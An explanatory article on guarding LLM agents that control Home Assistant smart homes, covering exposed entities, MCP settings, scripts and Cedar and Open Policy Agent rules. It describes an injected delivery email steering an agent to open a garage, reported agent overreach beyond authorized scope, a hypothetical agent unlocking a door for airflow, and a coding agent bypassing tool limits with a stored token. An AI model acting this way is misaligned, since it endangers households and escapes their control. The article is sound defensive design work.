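# Guardrails and policy engines for language-model assistants that control smart homes

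## From a spoken request to a moving lock: the steps that need authorization

In a smart home, the lights, heating, locks and appliances connect to software called the home hub, which can read their state and send them commands. Home Assistant, an open-source hub that can run on a small computer in the house, represents each thing it can control or read as an entity with a name such as lock.front_door. Thermostats and motion sensors are also entities.

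Households used to run hubs such as Home Assistant through apps, fixed automations and voice assistants that matched a sentence against known patterns. *AI agents for the smart home* announced in June 2024 that Home Assistant had begun letting language models from Google and OpenAI operate devices. Before then, a household could chat with a model through the hub, but the model could not switch anything on or off. Because models sometimes present invented statements as fact, the developers gave them the smallest of the hub's existing interfaces, which lets them control devices and ask about them but not administer the hub. The hub now also has a broader set of tools, for administrators only, that lets a model perform any action the hub supports.

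If a model can operate a lock, the system needs an authorization step to decide whether the model may do so for a particular person, door, and time.

An example home has two adults, a child and a guest. Its front-door lock, garage door and thermostat are all connected to the hub. Someone says to the voice assistant, "Let the delivery person in."

### From the sentence to the tool call

An agent is a language model that plans and calls tools in a loop to carry out a request. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, and a tool call is the model's structured request to run that function with given arguments. The model only produces text, so other software has to read the call and run the function, and it can check the call before doing so.

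Home Assistant's developer documentation shows the loop in sample code. The hub sends the model the user's words, the available tools and instructions for using them. If the model replies with a tool call, the hub checks the arguments against the tool's declared format, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The model can then make another call or give its final answer, and the sample code allows up to ten rounds.

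At the end of the chain, the action that unlocks the front door looks like this:

```yaml
action: lock.unlock
target:
  entity_id: lock.front_door
```

An agent with the administrators' tools can request the unlock action directly, while an agent with the narrower device-control tools reaches the same lock through a higher-level command. According to Home Assistant's *Unlock lock*, the target can be a single lock or a room, floor or label, in which case the hub unlocks every matching lock. Checking the arguments against the declared format catches a malformed call, but not a well-formed call to unlock the wrong door.

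The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 according to Granados (2026), is a common standard that lets an AI application find and call another program's tools. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* explains how applications such as ChatGPT and Claude can use MCP to control a home. The agent that unlocks the door may therefore run outside the hub, on a company's servers.

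### What the request leaves open

The February 2026 essay *Childproofing the Control Plane* notes that this same command does not specify which door it applies to, for how long, under what conditions, or what record to keep afterwards.

These gaps matter once the agent has to fill in a tool call. The courier could come through the front door or leave the parcel in the garage, and a household might accept one but not the other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that two routes to the same goal can need different permissions, so permission for one need not cover the other. How long the door may stay unlocked is harder to specify, because the unlock action has an optional field for a code but none for a duration. Locking the door again takes a second call, which the first call does not guarantee.

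The essay's list omits who asked. In a shared home that may be the most important gap, since a child alone in the house can use the same words as an adult expecting a parcel. Home Assistant passes each tool a record of the request that includes the language, the assistant and the device on which the conversation began, but has no separate field for the person who spoke.

### Three ways to open the wrong door

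An assistant can misunderstand a request and open the garage when the speaker meant the front door. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, give the example of a house with several robot vacuums on different floors, where finding the right vacuum is harder than changing its status. They took their test cases from the hardest category of HomeBench, a benchmark of smart-home instructions, in which one request mixes valid and invalid commands for several devices. The best model in the benchmark's original tests succeeded on 38% of that category. Those models are now old and current ones can probably do better, but some of the ambiguity is in the request itself, and a better model cannot remove it.

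An assistant can also do more than anyone asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines this as completing a harmless task while also taking actions that the user never authorized. The evidence comes from programming tools. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that the rate of such behavior in the coding agent Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when researchers deleted the sentence stating the authorized scope from the prompt. That result is worrying for homes, because people usually don't state the limits of a request when they speak to a home assistant. *Childproofing the Control Plane* gives a hypothetical example of an agent that hears "Make the house comfortable" and unlocks a door for airflow, though the essay's author had not yet connected an agent to a home.

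An agent can also overreach by reading data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) counts it as overreach when an agent looks through bank activity to help with a trip budget. In a home, the equivalent might be searching the indoor cameras to find out whether the courier has arrived.

Finally, an assistant can act on instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a fake delivery email could include a line telling the assistant to open the garage, and the model could treat it as an instruction from the household.

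No single check catches all of these. Suppose the adults have a rule that lets the assistant unlock the front door and open the garage in the daytime. The rule will stop an agent that tries either at midnight, but not one that picks the garage by mistake at noon. It also won't stop a daytime request from the planted email unless it checks where the request came from.

### How a home differs from an office

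Most tests of agents use office software or code, so their results apply only partly to homes. Office workers normally log in, but members of a household share devices, and an action that suits the speaker may not suit the others. *Childproofing the Control Plane* describes a rule that turned on the bedroom lights when motion was detected and woke a sleeping spouse. The owner changed the rule to keep the lights off if someone was already in the room. The lights then stayed off when the owner walked into a bedroom where only the dog was present, because the sensor could not tell a dog from a person.

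A smart-home hub has only the information its devices report. Home Assistant's *Lock* documentation lists "jammed", "unavailable" and "unknown" among a lock's possible states. A rule such as "unlock only if an adult is home" depends on the accuracy of the sensor or phone signal used to detect the adult.

Physical effects are also harder to reverse. An office can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but locking the door again does not remove a stranger who has already walked in. Refusing every risky action can also cause harm, because some are needed in an emergency. One of Home Assistant's published examples unlocks the front door when a smoke sensor goes off.

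### Instructions, guardrails and policy engines

The easiest precaution is to write a rule into the model's prompt, the text it receives before the user's request, such as "Never unlock a door unless an adult asks." Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions in *AgentPolicyForge*. Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, worked in simulated applications with rules about matters such as transfer limits and access to records. A second model wrote requests meant to get the agent to break a rule. With no rules in its prompt, the agent carried out a forbidden action in more than 98% of these episodes. With the rules in its prompt, it did so in between 13% and 15%, but it also refused about 9% of harmless requests.

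The instruction helped a great deal, but roughly one attack in seven still succeeded. These were deliberate attacks on office-like systems. A family's ordinary requests would presumably go wrong far less often, but a lock also has to withstand deliberate attacks.

Instructions do worse when the model lacks the facts that a rule depends on. For example, an assistant cannot reliably follow a rule about who is at home if it has no information about who is there. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), which tested models that lacked the relevant facts, adding the policy to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

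A prompt instruction is one more input to the model that proposes the action. If the model proposes a forbidden call anyway, the instruction cannot stop the hub from carrying it out. A guardrail is any check outside the main model that can block or change its inputs, outputs or tool calls. A guardrail can still perform worse than a prompt instruction. Shang and colleagues tested one ready-made guard model, PolicyGuard-4B, on an agent with no policy in its prompt. It let a forbidden call through in about 30% of attack episodes, about twice the rate for the prompt instruction alone. A guard that they trained themselves reduced the rate to about 8%.

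A policy engine is a program that takes a request and a set of written rules and returns permit or deny, the same way every time. Its verdict follows from the rules, so its mistakes come from a badly written rule or a false fact. A policy engine can serve as a guardrail, but many guardrails work differently. PolicyGuard-4B, for example, is a language model, and its verdict on an unfamiliar case is a learned judgment that nobody can derive from a rule. Shang and colleagues accept that software can check a rule directly if someone has written it as a complete executable check and the needed information is available in time. Their guard is for rules that exist only in ordinary language.

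A decision to keep a door locked has no effect unless something enforces it. Security engineers therefore separate the policy decision point, which works out whether the rules allow an action, from the policy enforcement point, which blocks the action or lets it pass. NIST, the US standards institute, lists both terms in its *Glossary*. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardizes the exchange between the two. The enforcement point sends a subject (who is asking), an action, a resource (the thing acted on) and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. The decision point returns true or false, and if it returns false, the request must not go forward.

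For the delivery, the action would be lock.unlock, the resource lock.front_door, and the context might be that it is two in the afternoon and one adult is home. Choosing the subject is harder. *Childproofing the Control Plane* sketches nearly the same mapping for the policy language Cedar, with the agent as the subject. Under that mapping, the rules can't distinguish the adult from the child unless another component adds the speaker to the context.

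### The eight steps

Going from the request "Let the delivery person in" to a moving bolt, with authorization throughout, takes eight steps. They do not have to run strictly in this order, and the fifth often has to finish before the fourth can.

1. Identify the requester. The system establishes whether an adult, the child, the guest or a television spoke, or at least admits that it cannot tell.

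2. Separate commands from other content. The courier's email may supply the arrival time. It has no authority to open anything. Zhou and Zhang put the principle generally: information can guide a decision without carrying any power to grant permission.

3. Limit the visible tools. If the household never makes the garage door available to the assistant, the model has no tool for opening it. The reverse does not hold. Zhou and Zhang distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it may do, and a lock on the assistant's list is still not a lock that everyone may open at any hour.

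4. Decide on the proposed call. This check comes after the model has filled in the details, because "unlock" may be acceptable for lock.front_door and unacceptable for the whole ground floor.

5. Supply facts about the home. The decision may need the time, the people present and the current state of the lock. NIST's name for the component that provides such facts is the policy information point.

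6. Obtain a person's approval. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. An approval has limits of its own, and a yes to the front door is not a yes to the garage. A decision point can also refuse for the moment and ask for stronger proof of identity.

7. Carry out the action at the hub. The hub should perform the call that passed the checks and no other. Zhou and Zhang describe how this can fail in an email system: the user permits one message to one person, but the software issues the agent a general credential for sending mail, and the mail service correctly accepts that credential for any recipient. A home has the same weakness if approval for one door reaches the hub as a credential that works on every lock.

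8. Record the action and allow access to be withdrawn. The adults should be able to find out later which door opened, when, and at whose request, and to end the guest's access when the guest leaves. Withdrawal works only on what has not yet happened. As Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request that the agent has already sent, and after a timeout the system may not know whether the request went through. If the connection drops just after the unlock command, someone has to check the door.

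## Limiting which devices and functions the model can use

The simplest way to stop a model from opening the garage is to leave the garage door off the list of things it can control. In Home Assistant, a household does this by choosing its exposed entities, the devices and sensors available to voice assistants and the models behind them. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024) gives the example of hiding a door lock and exposing only the sensor that detects whether the door is closed. The assistant can then report whether the door is closed, but it cannot check or operate the lock.

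Hiding a lock from the model provides protection that does not depend on the model's judgment. The model cannot operate the lock even if it misinterprets a request or treats a planted email as a command. However, the restriction also prevents an adult who is already in bed from locking up by voice.

### From the exposed list to a tool call

According to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), the hub's own voice assistant, Assist, by default first tries to match a spoken sentence to commands it knows and passes only what it cannot understand to a language model. Assist can handle "Turn on the kitchen light" alone, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" may go to the model. A guardrail that checks only the model's tool calls would therefore miss some commands, but the list of exposed entities applies to both Assist and the model.

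The hub assembles a set of tools for each request that reaches a model. Some of these tools come from integrations, the software that connects the hub to a brand of device or a service. According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, an integration's code receives details of the request and returns either tools with instructions for using them or nothing. A developer could therefore make a tool available for requests from the speaker in the parents' bedroom but not for those from the speaker in the child's room. This requires programming, and the code controls only the tools from its own integration.

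Most everyday commands reach the model as intents. An intent is a named command, such as turning something on, with blanks for details like the device's name or room. The model picks an intent and fills in the blanks, then the hub looks for an exposed entity that matches.

The hub then checks the call's arguments against the tool's declared format. If they don't match, it sends the error back to the model, which can then correct the mistake but can also look for another way to get the same result. A model's provider may run some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the hub doesn't run or validate those calls.

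The hub passes each tool a record that includes the language, the platform (the integration that runs the model) and a device_id field. This field shows where the conversation began, so a developer could write a tool that refuses any call from the guest-room speaker. That helps only to the extent that the device identifies who is speaking, which is unreliable because people go into each other's rooms.

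The assistant field selects which exposed list applies, but it currently has only one value, "conversation", so every model that the hub runs for conversation shares the same list. A household with a small model on a home computer and a stronger one in the cloud cannot expose the lock to only the stronger model. The closest it can come is to give the small model no device tools.

A short list also helps language models that run on a household's own computer through a program called Ollama. Home Assistant's *Ollama* recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities to such models. The exposed entities take up part of the limited text that the model can read at once, and smaller models make more mistakes. In a house with a hundred devices, following the recommendation means choosing which ones to expose, a decision most people would otherwise put off.

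### Device control and the administrators' tools

The hub comes with two sets of tools for models, and the exposed list limits only one of them. "Device control" lets a model read and control only exposed entities. "Home Assistant" lets a model read every entity, along with the hub's logs and history, and perform any action the hub supports. A model with the second set can therefore still control the front-door lock when the lock is not on the exposed list.

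Only administrators can use that broader set, and it does not work from voice satellites, the small devices with microphones placed around the house. An administrator typing to the model on a laptop can therefore access a hidden lock, but a guest talking to the same model through the kitchen satellite cannot, whatever they ask for.

The restriction applies to the account, so it doesn't stop the model's mistakes when the right person is logged in. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to sort out the day's deliveries, and the agent follows an instruction planted in an email to open the garage. The restriction allows the call because it comes from the administrator's account.

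The newest version of the hub gives models more administrative work. In the *2026.12* release notes of 2 December, Nijhof (2026) announced an AI assistant that helps people set up their homes. It can add integrations and organize areas, floors, labels and entities. These changes can affect locks indirectly, because an unlock command may name a room or a label instead of a single door. If an agent gives the front-door lock the wrong label, a later command to unlock everything with that label will unlock the front door, even though the agent never operated the lock.

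### What an outside AI app can reach by default

Applications such as ChatGPT and Claude connect to the hub through MCP. Someone in the household copies a web address from the hub into the app and logs in to the hub, which lets the app act through that person's account. The developers have been making this easier, and Nijhof (2026) advertised "connecting your AI in one click" in *2026.10*. Easier setup makes the default settings more important, because fewer people will open the options page while connecting.

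Under the default settings as of December 2026, the main address offers all sets of tools, including any that integrations add later. It accepts only administrator accounts, and its read-only option is off. A household that keeps these settings lets the app perform any action in the home, on hidden devices as well as exposed ones.

The administrator requirement prevents a child or guest who has only an ordinary account from connecting an app to the main address, but they can still connect one to a separate address for Device control, which accepts ordinary accounts. The requirement also doesn't limit what an app can do once an adult has connected it. If anything, it encourages adults to connect apps using their most powerful account.

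The hub also has a separate address for each set of tools, and the options the household chose for the main address don't apply to these. Home Assistant documents the differences as follows.

| | Main address | Device control address | Other individual addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools on offer | All sets, unless the household selects some | Device control | One set each |
| Administrator account | Needed by default | Not needed | Needed |
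| Read-only option | Available, off by default | None | None |

Even after an adult switches the main address to read-only, the Device control address still lets an AI app turn devices on and off, which the adult may not realize. Someone would have to enter that address in an app and log in, so the risk is more that a household will misjudge its own settings than that an agent will escape them.

If a household set up the connection before the options for all tools and for administrator accounts existed, both stay off after an upgrade so that existing apps keep working. Two homes on the same version of the hub can therefore have quite different protection. Where the option for all tools is on, a new integration can give the app more powers without anyone deciding that it should. For example, the integration for KNX, a wiring standard for buildings, adds its own tools, which the main address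 then offers automatically.

A household that wants a narrower connection can either keep the main address and select only Device control, or give the app the Device control address and log in with an ordinary account. In both cases, the exposed list applies again. Apps may also ask the user before they run a tool, but that depends on the app and its user.

### Labels on tools, and the switch that removes them

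Developers can label each tool with four annotations, which match those in the MCP standard. A tool is read_only if it changes nothing, and destructive if it can change or remove something that already exists. It is idempotent if repeating the same call has no further effect, and open_world if it reaches outside the hub. The hub's sample code declares a tool that tells the time as read-only and idempotent, and as neither destructive nor open-world.

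If a developer sets none of the four labels, the hub defaults to the worst case and treats the tool as one that writes, can make destructive changes, has a further effect when repeated, and interacts with outside systems. This is sensible because the most likely mistake is forgetting the labels.

The labels are less useful for telling a dangerous action from a trivial one. Switching on a lamp and unlocking a door both change something that already exists, so both fit the definition of destructive. Each label also applies to a whole tool rather than a particular call, so a general tool for turning things on has the same labels whether the model uses it on a reading lamp or an oven.

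More importantly, the annotations are hints meant to help the model decide when to call a tool, and the hub passes them to outside apps for the same use. A model can disregard them, just as it can disregard a sentence in its prompt.

The read-only option uses one of these labels more strictly. When it is on, the main address leaves out every tool without the read_only label. This removes the tool for performing any action and the tools that control devices, so the model has no tool that can unlock a door. Under the cautious default, a tool whose developer forgot the labels is removed too. However, a tool wrongly labeled as read-only stays available, because the option relies on the label and the documentation describes no test of whether it is true.

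Read-only access can still reveal a great deal. If the main address offers all its tools, the app can read every entity, the logs and the history. Anyone who obtained months of light, lock and motion-sensor records would know when the house is usually empty. A household that wants an app only to answer questions about the home can select only Device control and turn on the read-only option. This is about the most restrictive connection the documented options allow, and it also prevents the app from locking the front door.

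### What an access token opens

After login, the app sends an access token, a string that replaces the password, with each request. The hub treats anyone who sends the token as the account it belongs to. An app with an administrator's token can reach all the addresses for models. An app with an ordinary account's token can reach the Device control address, and also the main one if the household has relaxed its settings.

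Ideally, a household could issue a token that allowed only one action on one device, such as locking the front door. Home Assistant's documentation for MCP and for its language-model interface describes no such token. The documented limits apply to the account, the address and the list of exposed entities. Because these limits are not part of the token, they restrict a program only while it uses the interface where they apply.

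Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez wanted an agent that could troubleshoot a home and write automations. They rejected the hub's language-model interface because it was limited to intents over exposed entities and excluded administrative tasks. Instead, they wrote their own tools on top of the REST API, a set of web addresses through which any authorized program can read devices and send commands. As a result, the agent was constrained by the limits the researchers built into their tools and no longer by the list of exposed entities.

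The researchers gave the agent a temporary token that an authorized user could revoke from the hub's settings before it expired. This limited how long the agent had access but did not narrow what it could access. The researchers wrote that they meant to simulate a privileged user.

They kept the agent away from the software that manages the hub's operating system and network settings. When they asked it for information from that software, it tried to get it with the tools it had and failed. This is mildly encouraging, but they don't report the number of attempts, and they deliberately connected no critical devices. Their trial is evidence that the arrangement can run, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone should trust it with a lock.

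A limit built into the tools also works only if the agent has no other way to use the token. Many programming agents can read files and run commands on their host computer, and Home Assistant publishes instructions for connecting three of them, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. If such an agent found a stored token, it could bypass the limit by writing its own request to the REST API. Revoking the token would stop further requests, but someone would first have to notice the misuse. The December release helps a little with this by showing when each long-lived token was last used.

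Households can get the same broad access without writing code. A community project called ha-mcp connects AI apps to the hub through the REST API and a related interface. SmartHomeScene, a hobbyist site, counts more than 86 tools, which can edit automations, dashboards and the hub's configuration. It also notes that the model is not limited to what the voice assistant can see. According to PyPI's *ha mcp dev*, the file-editing tools are off until the user enables them. The same page describes a setup in which anyone with the secret web address can use the server unless the user turns on a Home Assistant login.

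### Which mistakes a device list catches

Even if a household keeps to Device control, the model can pick the wrong item from the list. The HomeBench benchmark gives some idea of how often this happens. Its approximately 175,000 requests involve one device or several, and many are impossible, such as a request to close the blinds in a room that has none. The model should not act on impossible requests. HomeBench's developers tested 13 models, and almost all did poorly on impossible requests and on requests for several devices.

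Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six newer models on 250 of the 4,414 mixed requests in HomeBench's hardest category. Without any special preparation, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss-120b and a Grok 4 model each scored between 86% and 87%. The Grok model reached 89.9% after the researchers used software to improve its prompt using worked examples. The weakest model, Gemma 2 27B, scored 34.3%. All six are old by December 2026 standards, and current models would probably score higher.

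These figures look like a leap from the 38% that the best model managed in the original tests, but the two numbers measure different things. The 38% is a success rate. The newer scores are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers. F1 combines precision (P), the share of the model's commands that were right, with recall (R), the share of the right commands that the model gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

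Suppose a request calls for five commands and the model gives five, four of them correct. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8, but the answer scores zero if success means getting the whole request right. A model can therefore average 90% F1 and still get one command wrong in many requests. F1 also weights all commands equally, so an error with a lamp lowers the score as much as an error with a lock.

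Letting the models work in a loop, observing results and trying again, did not help much on these tasks. Most scored slightly lower, and Gemma fell to 27.7%. The researchers also wrote a test about recovering from failures such as power cuts, disagreeing sensors and threats to life. No model averaged above 49%, but with only 25 test cases, the margins of error are too wide to rank the models.

A check against the exposed list would catch some of the errors that HomeBench tests for and miss others. The following examples assume a home with blinds in the bedroom but not in the study, a hidden front-door lock, and an exposed garage door.

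| Request | What the model proposes | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "Close the study blinds" | Close blinds in the study | Stops the call, since no such entity exists |
| "Close the study blinds" | Close the bedroom blinds instead | Lets it through |
| "Unlock the front door" | Unlock the front door | Stops the call, since the lock is hidden |
| "Open the front door" | Open the garage door | Lets it through |
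| "Turn the hall lamp blue" (the lamp is white only) | Turn the hall lamp blue | Lets it through, unless the hub also checks what the lamp can do |
| "Turn off the lamps and close the garage" | Turn off the lamps | Finds nothing wrong, since the missing call never arrives |

The check is good at catching invented devices. The hub finds no match for them, so the worst outcome is an error message. The check does not catch substitutions, where the model picks a real, exposed device that the speaker did not mean. These errors are more worrying in a home because a real device operates. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez report one combined score for each model and method, so their results don't show how many of the remaining errors were of each kind. A household can reduce the chance of substitution by exposing fewer devices, but then an adult who wants to lock up from bed may be unable to do so through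 the assistant.

### Locking without unlocking

That adult wants a voice assistant that can lock the front door but not unlock it. The exposed list cannot express this because it exposes or hides each entity as a whole, and lock.front_door is a single entity that handles both locking and unlocking.

Removing the tool for unlocking may not work either, because the hub's intents are general. In a 2024 copy of the source code on sudo.is, the model was instructed to use an intent called HassTurnOn to lock a lock, and HassTurnOff unlocked it. The same intents switch lamps on and off, so a household that removed HassTurnOff to protect the door would also have lost the ability to turn off the lights by voice. The code may have changed since, but any tool that controls many kinds of device has this drawback.

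Exposure settings also don't vary with the time of day. A device stays exposed until someone changes its setting, so a model that can open a lock at two in the afternoon can also open it at two in the morning.

A workaround is to use scripts, which are saved series of actions in Home Assistant. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that each exposed script becomes a tool the model can call directly. The household can hide the lock itself and expose a script that only locks it, so the model has no tool for unlocking it.

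A script can include conditions as well. For the courier, the household might write this one:

```yaml
unlock_for_delivery:
  alias: Unlock the front door for a delivery
  description: Works only between 9:00 and 17:00.
  sequence:
    - condition: time
      after: "09:00:00"
      before: "17:00:00"
    - action: lock.unlock
      target:
        entity_id: lock.front_door
    - delay: "00:02:00"
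    - action: lock.lock
      target:
        entity_id: lock.front_door
```

Outside those hours, the condition stops the script before it sends any command to the lock. During them, the script unlocks only the front door and sends the command to lock it again two minutes later. The model cannot change the hours, the door or the delay, none of which are fixed by the unlock command alone. A more careful version would check that the door is closed before locking it.

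Because this workaround hides the lock, the model can't check whether the door is locked unless the household adds a separate sensor that copies the lock's state. The model also receives only the script's description, so if the script stops at its time condition without returning a message, the model may wrongly report that the door is open.

The script also offers no protection if the agent has the administrators' tools, because the agent can then call lock.unlock directly. An app that connects through the main address with the default settings has those tools.

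This arrangement is manageable for one door, but a home with a front door and a garage needs four scripts, one to open and one to close each, and every script has its own copy of the permitted hours. If the adults decide that deliveries should end at six, they have to find and change every copy. The scripts also don't identify the speaker, so at noon they will open the door for the child as well as for an adult.

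## Policy engines that permit or deny each device action

A policy engine lets the household keep the delivery hours in one rule instead of copying them into every script. The engine checks every proposed action against the rules before a device carries it out.

Cedar is an open-source language for writing rules that permit or deny actions, with an engine that evaluates them. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, developed it for business software. Phil Windley's *Childproofing the Control Plane* uses it to sketch rules for Home Assistant.

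### How Cedar reaches a decision

A request to Cedar has the same four parts as a request under the Authorization API: the person or program asking (which Cedar calls the "principal"), the action, the resource and the context.

Each policy starts with "permit" or "forbid", followed by the principals, actions and resources it applies to. It can end with conditions, introduced by "when" or "unless". As Cedar's documentation explains, the engine evaluates each policy separately as true, false or an error, and then combines the results:

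1. If any forbid policy is true, the decision is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit policy is true, the decision is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is Deny.

Cedar denies any action that no policy permits (default deny), and a single forbid policy overrides any number of permit policies. The order of the policies does not affect the decision. AWS proved these properties of the engine with automated reasoning, but the proof does not cover mistakes in a household's own rules.

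Two policies are enough for the example home:

```cedar
// Evening heating
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"climate.set_temperature",
  resource == Entity::"climate.bedroom"
)
when {
  context.is_home &&
  context.local_hour >= 18 &&
  context.local_hour < 23
};

// No unlocking
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action in [Action::"lock.unlock", Action::"lock.open"],
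  resource in Group::"security_devices"
);
```

The forbid policy names two actions because Home Assistant's *List of available actions* has a separate action, lock.open, for locks that can also pull back the latch. The software that calls Cedar has to specify which devices belong to the group security_devices by listing each device's groups as its "parents" in the format that Cedar's *Entities and context syntax* describes.

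Suppose the assistant proposes to set the bedroom temperature at 19:00, with an adult at home. Cedar substitutes the details of the request into each policy. The principal, action and resource match the heating policy, and its condition holds because someone is home and the hour, 19, is between 18 and 23. The forbid policy is false because setting a temperature is not one of its two actions. One permit policy is true and no forbid policy is, so Cedar returns Allow.

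At 02:00 the same request matches the first part of the heating policy, but its condition fails because the hour, 2, is less than 18. No policy is satisfied, so Cedar denies the request by default.

When the assistant proposes to unlock the front door, the heating policy does not apply because the action does not match. The forbid policy does apply, because it matches the principal and the action, and the data lists lock.front_door as a member of security_devices. The decision is therefore Deny.

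| Request | Evening heating | No unlocking | Decision | Policy that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the bedroom temperature, 19:00 | True | False | Allow | Evening heating |
| Set the bedroom temperature, 02:00 | False | False | Deny | None |
| Unlock the front door | False | True | Deny | No unlocking |

Anyone can overturn the refusal at 02:00 by adding another permit, but a new permit alone cannot overturn the refusal to unlock the door. To let the assistant admit couriers, the adults would have to add a permit and also write an exception into the forbid. This extra step is useful for a lock because a permit that someone carelessly adds later will not let the assistant unlock the door.

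### What happens when a fact is missing

The heating policy needs to know whether anyone is home. If the phone signal that shows this fails and the request arrives without is_home, evaluating the condition produces an error, and Cedar skips the policy. Skipping a permit is safe, since the bedroom just stays cold. Skipping a forbid can open a door. Both of the following policies aim to keep the garage closed when nobody is home, but only one still works when the fact is missing:

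```cedar
// Cedar skips this one if is_home is missing
forbid (principal, action == Action::"cover.open_cover", resource)
when { !context.is_home };

// This one still blocks
forbid (principal, action == Action::"cover.open_cover", resource)
unless { context has is_home && context.is_home };
```

The second version first asks whether the fact exists. If it doesn't, the exception fails and the forbid applies.

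Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any policy produces an error. They decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 policies could start refusing everything after someone added a faulty 101st. The engine reports which policies failed, so the calling software can handle the error differently. A home system might sensibly refuse to unlock or open anything after an error but let the lights work as usual.

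### Windley's design for Home Assistant

Action names in Home Assistant combine a device type and an operation, as in climate.set_temperature. Windley's February 2026 mapping turns each Home Assistant action into a Cedar action and each entity into a resource. The principal is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and the context holds facts such as the time, the room and who is present.

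The mapping was still a design, because Windley had connected Cedar to OpenClaw but had not yet connected either to Home Assistant. It also covers only what an agent does to devices. An agent that reads months of motion-sensor history does not call any of the actions Windley lists, so a household would need to define an extra action for reading.

Windley's sample policies are short and easy to read, but none would load as printed because they lack the semicolon that Cedar's grammar requires after every policy. That error is easy to notice and fix, but several of the policies would still not work. The table shows the remaining problems.

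| Sample policy | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid unlocking doors | Leaves out lock.open | Blocks ordinary unlocking |
| Forbid opening the garage | Wrong action name, and == with a group | Never matches |
| Forbid disarming the alarm | Wrong action name | Never matches |
| Permit lights and heating | One action, light.set_brightness, does not exist | Works, since light.turn_on also sets brightness |
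| Permit heating in four named places | "is" with a group instead of a type | Does not load |
| Permit bedroom heating in the evening | None on its own | Works on its own |
| Forbid lasting changes to security settings | Names such as alarm.disarm and lock.change_default are not in the hub's list | Those parts never match |

The garage policy has two faults, either of which would disable it. It forbids an action called `garage.open_door`, but Home Assistant opens garage doors with `cover.open_cover`, a name Windley uses correctly elsewhere in the essay. It also checks whether the door belongs to a group by writing `resource == Entity::"garage_devices"`. In Cedar, two entities are equal only if they are the same entity, so this would match a request to open the group itself but not a request to open a door in it. Cedar tests membership with `in`, which is true for an entity itself and for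 everything below it in the hierarchy.

The policy for heating in named places has a more visible error. Windley put the name of a particular group after `is`, which the grammar does not allow. The `is` operator tests a resource's type, as in `resource is Photo`.

Another problem appears only when a household loads all the samples together. Windley's permit for lights and heating has no time limit, and it covers a group that includes climate devices. If the bedroom unit belongs to that group, the agent can heat the bedroom at 02:00, because the evening permit does not restrict the broader one. To enforce the evening hours, the household would have to remove the bedroom unit from the broader permit or add a forbid policy for the other hours.

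### When default deny saves the household

If someone adds the semicolons, removes the policy that does not load, and asks OpenClaw to open the garage, Cedar refuses by default because neither the garage policy nor any permit policy matches the request. The household would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the garage policy works.

A month later, the adults want the agent to open the blinds in the morning. Home Assistant treats blinds and garage doors as the same kind of device, a cover, so they might add this:

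```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"openclaw",
  action == Action::"cover.open_cover",
  resource
);
```

The agent can now open the garage because the permit rule applies to every cover and the forbid rule meant to exclude the garage has never matched anything. Default deny protects a household from a broken forbid rule only until someone writes a permit rule that applies to the same device. It does not protect a household that permits everything and relies on forbid rules to block the dangerous devices.

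A corrected garage policy needs the right names and the right operator:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"openclaw",
  action in [
    Action::"cover.open_cover",
    Action::"cover.toggle",
    Action::"cover.set_cover_position"
  ],
  resource in Entity::"garage_devices"
);
```

The forbid rule lists three actions because toggling a closed door or setting its position to fully open has the same effect as opening it. In general, the author of a forbid rule has to think of every action that could cause the harm. A permit rule that is too narrow causes only an inconvenience.

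Checking which policy decided the request is a better test than checking whether the garage stays closed, because the second check would not have caught the original mistake. If Cedar returns Deny and names no policy, Cedar denied the request by default and the forbid policy had no effect.

Cedar can also check policies against a schema, a file that lists the valid actions and entity types. Its validator reports unknown actions, so it would catch garage.open_door if the schema contained the hub's real action names. It can also catch some uses of == where the author meant "in", but only by comparing types. Windley gives devices and groups the same type, Entity, so the validator accepts a comparison between a device and a group. Giving groups their own type, as in the two-policy example above, lets the validator catch the mistake. Validation is optional and does not run when the engine decides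 a request, so someone has to remember to run it after each change.

Even a valid policy depends on each name continuing to refer to the same person or device. Cedar recommends never reusing identifiers. In its example, an employee named Jane leaves, and a new Jane inherits her permissions. Home Assistant lets people rename entities. If a family replaces the back-door lock and gives the new one a different name, a policy that uses the old name will not apply to the new lock.

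### The same rules in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent is another open-source policy engine, which companies use widely to control cloud software. Its language is called Rego. The two policies for the example home look like this:

```rego
package home

default allow := false

allow if {
    permitted
    not forbidden
}

permitted if {
    input.principal == "assistant"
    input.action == "climate.set_temperature"
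    input.resource == "climate.bedroom"
    input.context.is_home
    input.context.local_hour >= 18
    input.context.local_hour < 23
}

forbidden if {
    input.principal == "assistant"
    input.action in {"lock.unlock", "lock.open"}
    "security_devices" in data.groups[input.resource]
}
```

All the lines inside a pair of braces must hold. Like the Cedar version, this policy permits the request at 19:00 and denies the one at 02:00 and the one for the front door.

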